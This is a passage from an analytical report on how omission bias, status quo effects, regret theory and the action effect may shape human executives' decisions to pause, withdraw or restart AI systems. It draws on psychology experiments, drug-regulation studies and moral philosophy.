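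Sepehrinia and colleagues expected the difference partly because people feel committed to their own past choices and want to seem consistent. If so, the executive who approved a release should be slower to reverse it than a successor who had no part in it. The stories did not test this, because they did not specify whether the characters had chosen their starting positions.

A system's clean record may make people more reluctant to halt it. Baron and Ritov gave 41 people versions of the vaccine question in which flu was going to kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children in the coming year, varying only the current death rate. People were less willing to vaccinate when the current rate was lower, although they knew that it was about to rise and that the forecast was accurate. An AI system's record is usually evidence about its future, so a year without incidents is a reason to lower *p*. But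 a company that has already taken that year into account should not count it again as a reason to wait, particularly if something has changed, such as the skill of the people trying to misuse the system.

A pause reverses the roles again. The system now stays off until someone orders a restart, so resuming is the act and staying paused is the omission. The decision-maker with an action weight of 2 then treats the system like an unreleased one and restarts it only when the probability of a fault falls below 2 per cent. Suppose she pauses at 10 per cent and an investigation lowers the probability to 3 per cent. She should resume, because another pause of the same length would lose 4 units to avoid an expected harm of 3, but she keeps the system off, so the bias has delayed both the pause and the restart.

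How the company sets up the pause can change which option counts as the omission. If the system restarts automatically after two weeks, extending the pause is the act, and omission bias favours resuming even if nobody has found the fault. The status quo is harder to identify. Staff may see it as the stopped system, or as a running product that is briefly unavailable. No experiment described here shows which view people take, but the second seems more likely in the first few days.

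### Drugs on and off the market

The closest experimental parallel to withdrawing an AI model concerns medicines. In *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people to judge a drug that carried serious risks as well as benefits. Some had to decide whether to admit the drug to the market, and others whether to remove one that was already there. Some participants also expected to have to justify their judgments.

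People tolerated more risk from a drug already on the market than from one awaiting approval, which is the pattern the table predicts for AI systems. Having to justify the decision made the difference larger.

A person who has to explain her decision may look for the choice that is easiest to defend, rather than notice that she is treating the same risk in two ways. If she approves a drug, patients who suffer its side effects can blame her, and if she removes it, so can the patients who depended on it. People who would have benefited from a change she didn't make are less likely to complain. An AI company that requires executives to defend each withdrawal to the board might therefore make them slower to withdraw any system, unless they also have to defend each decision to keep one running.

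The experiment cannot show whether people were avoiding an act or protecting the status quo, because admitting a drug and removing one are both acts that change the status quo. Although the distinction hardly matters for predicting what a company will do, it matters for correcting that behavior, because a rule that requires a signature to keep a system running addresses only the reluctance to act.

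Real drug regulators seem to show at least half of the pattern. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the US Food and Drug Administration weighs errors of commission far too heavily relative to errors of omission when it approves drugs, and that its desire to avoid blame makes this worse. They also criticise its strong aversion to ambiguous risks, whose size is uncertain, and argue that the opposite attitude would be better.

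There is a good reason to be more open to uncertain risks, because a regulator that admits a drug learns more about it and can then keep it if the risk proves small or remove it if the risk proves large. AI companies can reason the same way when they release a model and watch how people use it. But this works only if they are willing to withdraw the model when the risk proves large. If they tolerate more risk once the model is in use, as Tetlock and Boettger's participants did with drugs, accepting an uncertain risk becomes much less attractive, and some of the caution before release makes sense.

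Unlike a regulator, an AI company also expects revenue from the product, so before release its self-interest works against any bias towards withholding it. After release, self-interest and omission bias both favour continuing. The drug experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about AI companies that continue too long than about ones that withhold too much. The effect may differ in size for AI, however. A patient whose drug disappears may die, while most customers who lose a chatbot can use another one, so the victims of halting an AI model will often attract less sympathy than those of removing a medicine.

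### Whether the difference is a mistake

So far, this report has used the neutral threshold as the standard and counted any departure from it as an error. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Equal harms deserve equal weight.
2. Leaving a system running is a mere omission.
3. So a company that gives less weight to harm from leaving a system running, because it is only an omission, is making a mistake.

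If the first premise is true, harms deserve equal weight however they come about, so the conclusion holds whether or not the second premise is true. A defender of the company therefore has to reject the first premise and argue that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But this defense works only if the second premise is true, because if running the system causes harm, the same principle counts against the company.

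#### Do equal harms deserve equal weight?

Some apparent objections to the first premise are really about how much harm each choice would do. Xiao and colleagues list several sensible reasons for keeping the status quo. Change can be costly, its results are often uncertain, and an arrangement that has worked so far will probably go on working. A company accounts fully for these reasons by including them in its estimates of *C*, *H* and *p*. They can also favour a rollback. If a company discovers a problem in a three-day-old update, the previous version is the one with the long record.

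The serious objection is that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five patients who need organs, even though five deaths are worse than one. Consequentialists, who judge choices only by their results, have to explain this differently, for instance by pointing out that nobody would trust hospitals that did such things. Other philosophers think people have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped.

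Baron and Ritov mention hurricane seeding, which means releasing particles into a storm's clouds in the hope of weakening it. Some people argued against seeding even if it would reduce the total harm, because the altered storm would hurt different people and the decision-makers would be responsible for it. Baron and Ritov regard this as bias because it prevents people from reducing harm, which is what they want. But someone who also wants to avoid injuring anyone herself has a different goal, and she is not obviously failing to pursue it.

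Philosophers are unlikely to settle this soon, and an AI company can't wait for them. A more useful question is what the objection would imply for the company if it is right.

#### Is leaving a system running a mere omission?

A company that leaves its model on continues to supply the computers, answer each user's request and collect the fees. People would ordinarily say it has done nothing, and the decision involves no new act, but the system runs because the company keeps operating it.

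Warren Quinn discussed a similar case in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989). A driver is taking a train to rescue five people. The train runs on automatic control, so he doesn't have to do anything to keep it moving. He sees a man trapped on the track ahead and could brake, but that would end the rescue, so he lets the train go on and it kills the man. Quinn held that this is closer to killing than to letting die, because the train kills the man by moving forward, as the driver wants it to, even though he would much prefer the track to be clear.

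A company that ignores a warning because it wants to keep its model in service is in much the same position. It doesn't want anyone to be harmed, but it wants the model to keep running, and the harm comes from the model running. If Quinn is right, the company is doing harm and not just allowing it.

The comparison is weaker when a criminal misuses the model, because the criminal's own choice comes between the company's conduct and the harm. Many people would say that the company enabled the harm and the criminal did it. The company cannot use this defence when the model itself breaks into somebody's computers.

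The medical debate about withholding and withdrawing treatment concerns the other option, halting. Baron and Ritov observe that many people will not stop life-sustaining treatment that they would not have started for the same patient. A patient can then remain on a ventilator only because somebody connected it before the facts were known. According to the American Medical Association's code of ethics, stopping may feel different from not starting, but there is no ethical difference between them. Supporters of this view add that if doctors could not stop a treatment, they would hesitate to try it on patients it might help.

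Some people feel that switching off a ventilator is an act that kills. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) argues that this depends on who provides the help and whether it needs to continue. A doctor who stops treatment she has been providing lets the patient die, because she stops giving help that he still needs from her, whereas an intruder who switches off the same machine kills him.

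On this view, a company that halts its own hosted model resembles the doctor, because it stops supplying something it had been providing to customers from day to day. The US government, which forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, was more like the intruder, though a government may have the authority to intervene. So if Quinn and McMahan are both right, the usual labels are reversed, and continuing to run a system is closer to doing harm, while halting it is closer to allowing harm.

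The comparison has limits. A ventilator rarely endangers anyone outside the room, while an AI model may harm strangers who never agreed to use it, which strengthens the case for stopping it. But customers may have given up alternatives because the company promised to keep the service running. Breaking that promise wrongs them even if the company is only withdrawing help. The company can reduce that wrong by giving notice or offering an earlier version, when the danger leaves time for either.

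#### What a maker owes after the sale

Even if leaving a system running is an omission, it does not follow that the company may discount the harm, because some people have a duty to prevent harm and others do not. Baron and Ritov point out that many countries have had no law against failing to rescue a stranger. But someone who digs a pit and learns that a child is walking towards it cannot excuse himself by saying that he is only standing there, because he created the danger.

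Product law treats manufacturers somewhat similarly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, a seller who learns of a danger after the sale can be liable for failing to warn customers if a reasonable person would have warned them. The duty to recall is narrower. A seller is liable for not recalling a product only if the government has required a recall, though it can also be liable for carelessly carrying out a recall it began itself.

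That second rule seems a weak basis for arguing, in defense of AI companies, that leaving a faulty hosted model in use is less serious than releasing it. Recalls are a heavy burden for manufacturers, who must trace goods scattered among thousands of owners and persuade people to return them. A company that hosts its own model can switch it off for everyone in an evening, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If it keeps providing the model after learning of the fault, it looks more like a manufacturer still selling a faulty heater than one that sold the heater last year. Open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall, are closer to the heater sold last year.

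The distinction between doing and allowing can therefore justify caution before release but not leniency afterwards. Suppose a company believes that harm it does counts double. If running the model counts as doing harm, the company should double the 100 units both before and after release, which gives a threshold of 2 per cent at both stages. If it rejects the distinction, the threshold is 4 per cent at both. To defend a threshold of 8 per cent for halting, it would have to show that switching off its own service does harm, that keeping the service on only allows harm, and that having built the system gives it no special duty to the people at risk.

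## Anticipated regret and regret theory

An executive deciding whether to pause a system may imagine how she would feel if she paused it and learned that nothing was wrong, or kept it running and learned that people were hurt. Decision theorists have built rules around such comparisons, and the rules don't depend on which option counts as the act. In the running example, they can make her much quicker to pause than someone who only adds up expected losses. Anticipated regret makes her slower to pause only if a needless pause would trouble her more than the resulting losses warrant, and psychologists have found some reason to think it might.

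### The minimax regret rule

The simplest of these rules doesn't use probabilities. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, credits the underlying theory to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald belonged to a school that refused to assign probabilities to hypotheses, so he needed a way to choose without them.

Under the rule, a person first works out her regret for each option in each possible state of the world. Her regret is the difference between how well she could have done if she had known the true state and how well she does with that option. She then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

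In the running example, if the fault is real, the best choice is to pause and lose 4 units. Someone who continued and lost 100 has a regret of 96. If there is no fault, the best choice is to continue and lose nothing, so someone who paused has a regret of 4.

| | Fault is real | No fault | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Pause | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Pausing has the smaller maximum, so the company should pause.

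Savage also allows the person to draw lots, which changes the answer slightly. If she pauses with probability *q*, her expected regret is 96(1 − *q*) if the fault is real and 4*q* if it is not. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at *q* = 0.96. Her expected regret is then 3.84 units in either state, slightly less than the 4 units she risks by always pausing. Strictly applied, the rule requires the company to draw lots and pause in 96 cases out of 100. A company that can estimate *p* has no reason to do this because, as Savage points out, an average of two options cannot be better than the better of the two.

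The obvious weakness of the rule is that it does not depend on *p*, so the company should withdraw the system whether the chance of a fault is one in two or one in a million. But the rule does not always lead to withdrawal. If withdrawing the system would lose 60 units, a needless withdrawal has a regret of 60 and continuing with a fault has a regret of 40, so the company should leave the system running unless it chooses by lot. If it followed the rule of minimising the worst possible cost, it would withdraw the system, because 60 is less than 100. Savage complains that people confuse these two rules and so think minimax regret far more pessimistic than it is.

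He also adapts the rule to a group whose members agree about the losses but not the probabilities, as must often happen inside an AI company. Suppose a safety lead thinks the chance of a fault is 20 per cent and a product manager thinks it is 1 per cent. By the safety lead's estimate, continuing would lose 20 units and pausing would lose 4, so continuing wastes 16. By the product manager's estimate, continuing would lose only 1 unit, so pausing wastes 3. The group should compare the most that each option wastes by any member's estimate and choose the option with the lower figure, which here is the pause.

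Savage's main objection to this version is that it is undemocratic, since an opinion has the same influence no matter how many people hold it. In the running example, any member who puts the probability above 8 per cent can force a pause, because she thinks continuing wastes more than 4 units and nobody can think pausing wastes more than that. Savage also warns that members might lie about their probabilities to get their way.

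### Regret theory

In 1982, economists published a theory that accounts for both regret and probability. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tried to explain why people often depart from expected utility theory, the standard account in which a person chooses the option with the highest average value. He suggested that money alone may not fully describe an outcome, because someone who learns that another option would have paid better also feels regret, and may give up some return to avoid it. Loomes and Sugden (1982), in *Regret theory*, independently developed the same idea and presented it as an alternative theory of rational choice.

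On this theory, a person choosing between options A and B compares them state by state. She chooses A when

sum over all states of: probability of the state × *Q*(value of A − value of B) > 0.

The function *Q* turns each difference in value into a weight. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, require *Q* to be increasing, so a larger advantage always counts for more. *Q* must also be skew-symmetric, meaning that *Q*(−*d*) = −*Q*(*d*). If A does better than B by 10 units, this counts in favour of A exactly as much as doing worse by 10 units would count against it.

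The theory's distinctive assumption is that *Q* is convex for gains, so an advantage of 20 units counts for more than twice as much as an advantage of 10. Economists call this *regret aversion*. A regret-averse person cares disproportionately about avoiding the choice that could turn out to be a huge mistake. If *Q* is linear, regret has no effect and the theory makes the same predictions as expected utility.

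One way to derive *Q* is to add a term *R* to the value of what a person gets. *R* represents how she feels about the comparison with the alternative, and it is positive when her choice did better and negative when it did worse. *Q*(*d*) then equals *d* + *R*(*d*) − *R*(−*d*), where *R*(*d*) is the pleasure of having chosen the better option and −*R*(−*d*) is the regret she avoided by not choosing the worse one.

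In the running example, pausing is 96 units better than continuing if the fault is real and 4 units worse if it is not. She should therefore pause when

*p* × *Q*(96) > (1 − *p*) × *Q*(4).

If *Q* is a straight line, this becomes 96*p* > 4(1 − *p*), and the threshold is the neutral 4 per cent. Now suppose that *Q* squares each difference and keeps its sign. The condition becomes

9,216*p* > 16(1 − *p*), or *p* > 16/9,232, which is about 0.17 per cent.

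Someone this averse to regret would pause on a warning that had a 1 in 500 chance of being real, even though pausing would lose 4 units to avoid an expected harm of 0.2 units.

Regret aversion alone therefore favours pausing whenever the possible harm is much larger than the loss from a pause. Bleichrodt and colleagues mention research that uses regret to explain a similar choice in insurance, where people pay a higher premium for a low deductible so that they will pay less after an accident.

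This person's threshold would rise back to 4 per cent only if she gave her regret over a needless pause 24 times its ordinary weight. The 16 in the formula would then become 384, and 384/(9,216 + 384) is 4 per cent.

### How averse to regret people are

Squaring the differences keeps the arithmetic simple, but it exaggerates people's regret aversion. Bleichrodt and colleagues measured *Q* in an experiment with 82 students in Rotterdam. For each student, they first found a series of sums that the student regarded as equally spaced in value. For the median student, these were €200, €390, €610, €810, €1,000 and €1,220.

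They then offered the students pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet paid €610 with probability *p* and €200 otherwise, while the second paid €200 with probability *p* and €390 otherwise. The first bet could beat the second by two steps or lose to it by one, much as a pause may save a lot or lose a little. The researchers looked for the probability at which each student found the two bets equally good. If an advantage of two steps counts twice as much as an advantage of one, that probability is a third. For someone averse to regret, the probability is lower because the larger advantage counts more than twice as much.

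The median answer was 40 per cent, so these students gave the larger difference less weight than a person with no regret aversion would. The table compares the weights from the median data with those for a straight line and a squared *Q*.

| Size of the difference, in steps | Straight line | Measured | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.53 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.18 | 16 |
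| 5 | 5 | 4.33 | 25 |

From the third step on, each step added more than the one before, as the theory predicts. But the second step added only about half as much as the first, so five steps counted for less than five times as much as one. Suppose pausing a system would be five steps better than continuing if there was a fault and one step worse if there was not. The neutral threshold would be 1/6, or about 17 per cent. A squared *Q* would lower it to 4 per cent, while the measured weights would raise it to 19 per cent.

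In the running example the larger difference is 24 times the smaller, which is outside the range the experiment covered. Bleichrodt and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to the median data. If that curve applied to the example, with 96 units as its highest point, the threshold would be about 3.2 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because the curve does not capture the slow start in the data, and the 4 units lost by pausing fall in that part.

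The students also differed from one another. Of the 56 the researchers analysed, 30 had a mostly convex *Q* and 12 had a mostly concave one, the opposite of regret aversion. The researchers had excluded 26 others, 16 of them for extreme risk aversion. The bets were for at most about €1,220, and an executive who imagines her company's model shutting down a hospital may find the thought of regret overwhelming in a way the students did not.

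Still, in the best measurement here, *Q* is so close to a straight line that there is little reason to expect regret aversion alone to move a company far from the neutral threshold. Even a modest extra dislike of regretting a pause could outweigh the effect of regret aversion.

### Regretting what one did

In regret theory, a loss from acting counts the same as an equal loss from not acting. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky cast doubt on this in 1982 with a story about two investors, which Feldman reproduces in *What is normal?*. Paul owns shares in company A. He considered switching to company B but decided against it, and now finds that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had switched. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A, and now finds that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had kept his old shares. Both men hold the same shares and have missed the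 same gain. When asked who feels greater regret, 92 per cent of 138 participants chose George.

This was the first demonstration of the action effect. Kahneman and Tversky explained it by how easily each man can imagine having chosen differently. George only has to picture himself leaving things alone, while Paul has to picture himself doing something he did not do. An executive who pauses a system for no good reason is in George's position, since she can easily imagine the ordinary week her customers would have had without the pause.

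Feldman lists many successful replications of the effect, including some in different cultures, and Sepehrinia and colleagues also reproduced it. The effect can weaken or reverse when acting is the norm.

However, the 92 per cent may be misleading because participants had to name one of the two investors. Ioannis Evangelidis and Manissa Gunadi ran seven preregistered studies for *How elicitation procedure shapes beliefs about others* and found that most people stopped attributing stronger feelings to the person who acted once they could easily answer that both felt the same. According to *Do we really feel stronger emotions when we act?*, a summary from Evangelidis's business school, Esade, most people also gave similar ratings when they rated each person's feelings separately. People who consistently thought that acting led to stronger feelings were a minority in six of the seven studies.

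These results make it unsafe to assume that nearly every executive would regret a needless pause more than an equally harmful failure to pause. They don't show that the action effect is an illusion, though. If most people see no difference and nearly everyone else picks George, forcing a choice will exaggerate a real tendency. The studies also asked how other people would feel, and an executive about to sign an order might expect more regret for herself than she would attribute to a stranger in a story.

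A pooled estimate would help, and Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman are conducting a registered meta-analysis, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the results were known. In *Action-Effect Meta-Analysis* (2022), their reply to those reviewers, they expected the effect to be generally robust, though weaker in some conditions and reversed in a few. *Meta-analysis on action-effect*, a notice from the European Association of Social Psychology, asked researchers to send in data by 31 July 2024. The abstract of the approved plan left blanks for the number of studies and the size of the effect. Yeung and Feldman know the field well, but their expectation can't replace those results.

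The threshold depends on how much extra weight people give to regretting an act, and even a reliable average might not reveal that weight. The two-investor question shows only which investor people think feels worse. The table gives the threshold in the running example for several possible weights.

| Weight on regret over a needless pause | Threshold with a straight-line *Q* | Threshold with a squared *Q* |
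|---|---|---|
| 1 (no action effect) | 4% | 0.17% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 29% | 1.7% |
| 24 | 50% | 4% |

With a straight-line *Q*, a weight of 2 is enough to make an executive clearly too slow to pause. Her threshold is slightly lower than the 8 per cent produced by an action weight of 2, because the regret applies only when the pause proves needless, whereas the action weight increases the loss from every pause. With a squared *Q*, she would pause too readily at any weight below 24. The measured *Q* is much closer to a straight line, so the action effect could well make executives too slow to pause, if they feel it at all.

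Itzkin, Van Dijk and Azar (2016), in *At Least I Tried*, gave 330 Israelis the two-investor story and five others. People who focused more on achieving gains than on avoiding losses attributed less regret to those who had acted. If technology companies tend to promote such people, their managers may feel less regret than other people would about having acted wrongly. But *At Least I Tried* measured how people think others feel, and ambitious managers may still hate to interrupt a product they have spent years building.

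Companies also make many of these decisions in groups. *Do we regret group actions more than group inactions?* (2025) reports three experiments about the 2024 deadlock in the US Congress over aid to Ukraine. Participants read that the deadlock had done harm and that Congress had decided on it either actively or passively. The individual experiments had mixed results, but the combined data showed a small action effect. A committee that votes to pause may therefore feel some extra regret if the decision was wrong, but probably not ten times as much.

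What people notice may affect their regret more than whether they acted. Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues (2026), in *What you see is what you regret*, found that drawing attention to some of the available options increased regret over both actions and omissions. An executive who looks every morning at a chart of revenue lost during the pause will think about the option she gave up. If she looked instead at a list of attacks the model could have carried out, she might regret the pause less.

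A good reason for acting may also reduce regret. *Investigating the conditional effects of action versus inaction decisions on regret* (2026) proposes that people who acted for a justified reason defend the choice to themselves when it first goes badly. If so, a company that wrote down why it paused would regret the pause less when problems first appeared, but defending the choice could also lead it to prolong a needless pause.

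### When a pause hides what would have happened

Savage disliked the word "regret" for the quantity in his rule because he thought it was "charged with emotion" and likely to suggest that people always find out how much better they could have done. Often they don't, which matters a great deal for decisions to pause AI systems.

If a company keeps a faulty system running and the system does serious damage, the company will probably find out, and it will know that a pause could have prevented the damage. If the company pauses the system, it may never learn what would have happened otherwise. For example, nobody can observe what OpenAI's models would have done if the company had not paused their training for two weeks in 2026.

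People expect less regret when they don't expect to learn whether they were wrong. The executive with a straight-line *Q* and a weight of 2, for example, has a threshold of 7.7 per cent and counts a needless pause as 8 units, 4 of actual loss and 4 of regret. If she expects to find out about a needless pause only half of the time, she expects 2 units of regret instead of 4, and her threshold falls to 6/102, or 5.9 per cent. If she expects never to find out, it falls to the neutral 4 per cent.

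Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues tested the effect of expected feedback in 1996. Participants chose between a riskier gamble and a safer one that were about equally attractive, and everyone expected to learn the result of the gamble they chose. Some also expected to learn the result of the riskier gamble even if they rejected it, and others expected this for the safer one. People tended to choose the gamble whose result they would learn anyway. This protected them from regret because the result of the rejected gamble would stay hidden. Expected feedback could therefore make people more cautious or more daring.

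Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in 2004. In the Dutch Postcode Lottery, a person's postcode is the ticket number, so people who did not buy a ticket can learn from their neighbours that they would have won. Anticipated regret helped predict whether people intended to play this lottery, but not whether they intended to play an ordinary one, where non-players never learn what they missed.

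A company that pauses a model usually doesn't learn what would have happened otherwise, like someone who stays out of an ordinary lottery. But if a rival keeps a very similar model running, the company can see a likely outcome, like someone whose neighbours all have tickets. If the rival's model runs for months without trouble, the executive will have good evidence that her pause was needless, and she may anticipate this when deciding whether to pause. Coordinated pauses would remove both that comparison and the competitive loss.

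Hidden outcomes also make a pause harder to justify to other people. The board sees lost revenue and no disaster whether the pause prevented a disaster or was a false alarm. Even if an executive follows the neutral rule, most of her pauses may be false alarms, and she may be unable to show which ones prevented a disaster. If she continues and nothing happens, the board sees a working product and a manager who stayed calm.

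The same lack of feedback may therefore lead her to expect less regret and more blame. Zeelenberg's participants did not have to defend their gambles to a board, so his experiments cannot show whether regret or blame matters more. Tetlock and Boettger found that having to justify a decision made people even more tolerant of risky drugs that were already on the market, which suggests that blame may matter more to an executive.

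An executive who pauses an AI system can sometimes find out whether the pause was needed, for instance by testing a copy in isolation. If the copy misbehaves, the pause is easy to defend, but if it doesn't, everyone can see that she may have stopped the system for nothing. If she fears regret, she has a reason to avoid the test, though the company would learn from either result.

### Objections to regret theory

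One objection to regret theory is that it allows circular preferences. Suppose a company knows its AI system has one of three equally likely faults and could pause the system, roll it back or add monitoring. The table shows how many units of harm each response would prevent.

| | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Roll back | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Add monitoring | 30 | 10 | 20 |

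Each response prevents 20 units of harm on average, so someone who only counts expected harm is indifferent between them, but someone with a squared *Q* has a preference within each pair. Compared with rolling back, pausing is worse by 10 units for each of the first two faults and better by 20 for the third. Squaring these differences and keeping their signs gives −100, −100 and +400, so she prefers pausing to rolling back. By the same arithmetic, she prefers rolling back to monitoring, and monitoring to pausing.

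Critics regard this as irrational because someone could exploit it with a "money pump". If she would pay a little to exchange each option for the one she prefers, three exchanges would leave her with her original option and less money.

Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, replied by extending the theory to choices among more than two options. They show that in this version a person whose pairwise preferences form a circle does not cycle through the options forever, and that nobody can bankrupt her through repeated trades. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derived a form of regret theory from axioms much like Savage's for expected utility, but without requiring that preferences never form a circle. In his extension to several options, a person's ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. A company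 choosing among all three responses at once would then have no reason to cycle through them, since each has the same advantages over the others.

This seems a good reply to the money pump, but it oddly implies that the company's preference between a pause and a rollback might depend on whether somebody at the meeting has mentioned monitoring. The problem cannot arise when the only options are to pause or continue, so it does not affect the thresholds above.

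A more damaging objection comes from Sugden and Chris Starmer, who found in 1993, according to Bleichrodt and colleagues, that much of the apparent support for regret theory came from *event-splitting*. People give an event more weight when an experimenter describes it as two smaller events, even if the total probability is the same. In a company, a 4 per cent chance of "a harmful fault" may look less worrying than a 2 per cent chance of a data leak and a 2 per cent chance of a cyberattack, listed on separate lines. If a manager would pause the system after reading the second version but not the first, regret doesn't explain the difference.

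Bleichrodt and colleagues designed their bets to avoid event-splitting and still found more students with a convex *Q* than with a concave one. This only partly answers the objection, because the effect was small and, for most students, ran the wrong way for the smallest differences. One of their three consistency checks also failed, because two measurements of the weight of a two-step difference differed by more than chance would explain. They think mental shortcuts and the points from which people measured their gains may explain the deviations. Regret theory is probably at best a partial description of how people choose.

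Scholars also disagree about whether people should choose this way. Bell, Loomes and Sugden have defended regret theory as a guide to sensible choice, and the case is fairly strong for someone betting her own money. Regret is unpleasant, and she may reasonably pay to avoid it, as she might for a more comfortable seat. The case is much weaker for an executive, because most of the harm from a faulty system, and much of the harm from halting a sound one, falls on other people. Her regret is real, but it is one person's discomfort and should count for very little beside losses to millions of users.

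## When people regret not acting more than acting

An executive who would regret a needless pause more than a harmful failure to pause will tend to wait too long. But this tendency to regret action more than inaction, called the action effect, depends on the situation, and in some situations people regret inaction more. A single accident could suddenly move an AI company from one kind of situation to the other by changing what its managers regard as the normal thing to do.

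### Norm theory

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the action effect to how easily people can imagine having chosen differently. *Norm theory*, which Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, adds that this is easier after unusual behaviour, because people only have to picture the usual behaviour in its place. Doing nothing is usually the normal choice, so people tend to regret action more than inaction. Where acting is normal, the theory predicts an *inaction effect*, in which people regret a bad outcome more when it followed from not acting.

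Kahneman and Miller showed the importance of habit with a story about two drivers, both of whom act. Mr Jones almost never picks up hitch-hikers, and Mr Smith often does. Each gives a man a lift, and the man robs him. Feldman and Albarracín's *Norm theory and the action-effect* (2016) reports that 88 per cent of 138 participants expected Jones to feel more regret, but 77 per cent expected other people to criticise Smith more.

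Regret seems to have depended on each man's own habits, and criticism on what other people consider sensible. Like Smith, an executive whose company has released every model on schedule may feel little regret if the next release goes badly, because she did what she always does. Outsiders may still blame her for the habit.

### Football coaches after a defeat

In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002), Dutch students read about two football coaches. One fields three new players for the next match, the other keeps the same team, and both teams lose 3–0. Some students also read that both teams had won their previous match 4–0, and others that both had lost it 4–0. The table combines the answers of 390 students in three experiments.

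| Previous match | More regret for the coach who changed the team | More regret for the coach who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost | 31% | 69% |

These students had to choose one coach, and forced choices can exaggerate differences in regret. But the reversal doesn't depend on the forced choice, because it also appeared when 75 of them rated each coach's regret separately, on a seven-point scale, before choosing. After an earlier defeat, they gave an average of 4.8 to the coach who kept his team and 2.9 to the one who changed it. After a win, the averages were 3.3 and 5.2.

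The same students thought that a coach who changed nothing after a defeat was more responsible for the next defeat. Once the researchers controlled for these ratings of responsibility, the result of the earlier match no longer helped to predict regret. Zeelenberg and his co-authors conclude that responsibility explains the effect, though students who had already decided whom to hold responsible may have matched their regret ratings to that decision.

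An earlier defeat has less effect on judgments of regret when it reveals little about the team. In another experiment, both coaches ran amateur teams. When the teams had just lost to other amateurs, 38 of 50 students thought the coach who made no changes would feel more regret. When they had lost to professionals, only 27 of 50 did. If AI executives think the same way, an accident that exposes a fault in their own system should make them much more willing to halt it than an accident that could have happened to any company.

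### What a workplace treats as normal

Most AI executives facing a warning work in companies with strong habits, though they have not just suffered a defeat. To test the effect of such habits, Feldman and Albarracín gave the two investors in Kahneman and Tversky's story an employer and raised the missed gain to $1 million.

In one experiment with 154 Americans, 48 per cent of participants who read that the firm's traders lived by the motto "go for it!" thought George, who switched, felt more regret. The share was 87 per cent when the motto was "if it isn't broken, don't fix it!" and 71 per cent when participants read about no motto. It made no clear difference whether the traders had made up their own minds or tossed a coin.

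A norm of acting removed the action effect here but did not clearly reverse it. The same was true when 116 people imagined making the investment decision themselves, in a society that valued either action or inaction. Each person rated their regret about only one decision, from 0 to 6. In the society that valued inaction, average regret was 5.5 after switching and 2.3 after staying put. In the society that valued action, it was 4.2 after switching and 4.9 after staying put, a difference that could be due to chance.

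To check whether people regret breaking a norm only because they fear disapproval, Feldman and Albarracín told 329 people that the two investors were cousins whose family would never learn which of them had switched. The family's norms still affected the answers. A company's norms may therefore affect an executive's regret even when nobody else will know what she decided.

Feldman later distinguished three meanings of "normal": what a person has done before, what the situation or role calls for, and what the people around them do. Across four experiments, changing any one of these from inaction to action shifted regret towards inaction by 0.59 to 0.75 standard deviations. He had predicted that past behaviour would matter least, but it mattered most in the final, preregistered experiment, so the order of importance is uncertain.

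The effects added up. Participants rated who would feel more regret on a scale from 1 (certainly the person who did not act) to 6 (certainly the person who acted). When two of the three favoured acting, the average answer was between 2.3 and 2.8, and when all three did, it was 2.1. These averages are clearly below the midpoint of 3.5, so they show an inaction effect, not just a weaker action effect. But Feldman told participants what was normal, whereas in a real company the sales team may regard a release as normal while the safety team regards a delay as normal.

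### Goalkeepers who dive

Professional goalkeepers make the same decision often, with large sums at stake, so they provide a test outside the laboratory. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. A goalkeeper must choose whether to dive left, dive right or stay in the centre before he can see clearly where the ball is going.

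Goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only 18 of the kicks (6 per cent), although 29 per cent of the kicks went there. They saved 6 of those 18 (33 per cent), but only 13 per cent of the kicks they dived for. Bar-Eli and colleagues attribute the diving to *action bias*, a preference for acting even when not acting would do better. They argue that because diving is normal, a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after diving.

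In a survey of 32 leading Israeli goalkeepers, 25 considered diving more normal than staying in the centre. The evidence about regret was weaker. Seventeen expected to feel equally bad about a goal whatever they had done, and most of them gave the worst possible rating every time. Of the other 15, eleven expected to feel worse after staying in the centre and four after diving.

There is also a good case that the goalkeepers were not making a mistake. If they stayed in the centre more often, kickers would notice and aim for the corners, and staying would lose its advantage. Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to the way kickers currently behave. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) treats the objection as decisive. It models each penalty as a game between two players who anticipate each other, and uses several data sets, including 1,043 penalties from the German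 Bundesliga. On that analysis, goalkeepers' choices are on average very close to the best possible.

Cognition and Culture's *The social rationality of footballers* suggests another defence, that footballers may sensibly try to avoid reproach as well as failure. A goalkeeper who stands still while the ball flies into the corner looks as if he did nothing to stop it. This resembles DeScioli and colleagues' explanation of why people choose omissions, except that here acting is safer.

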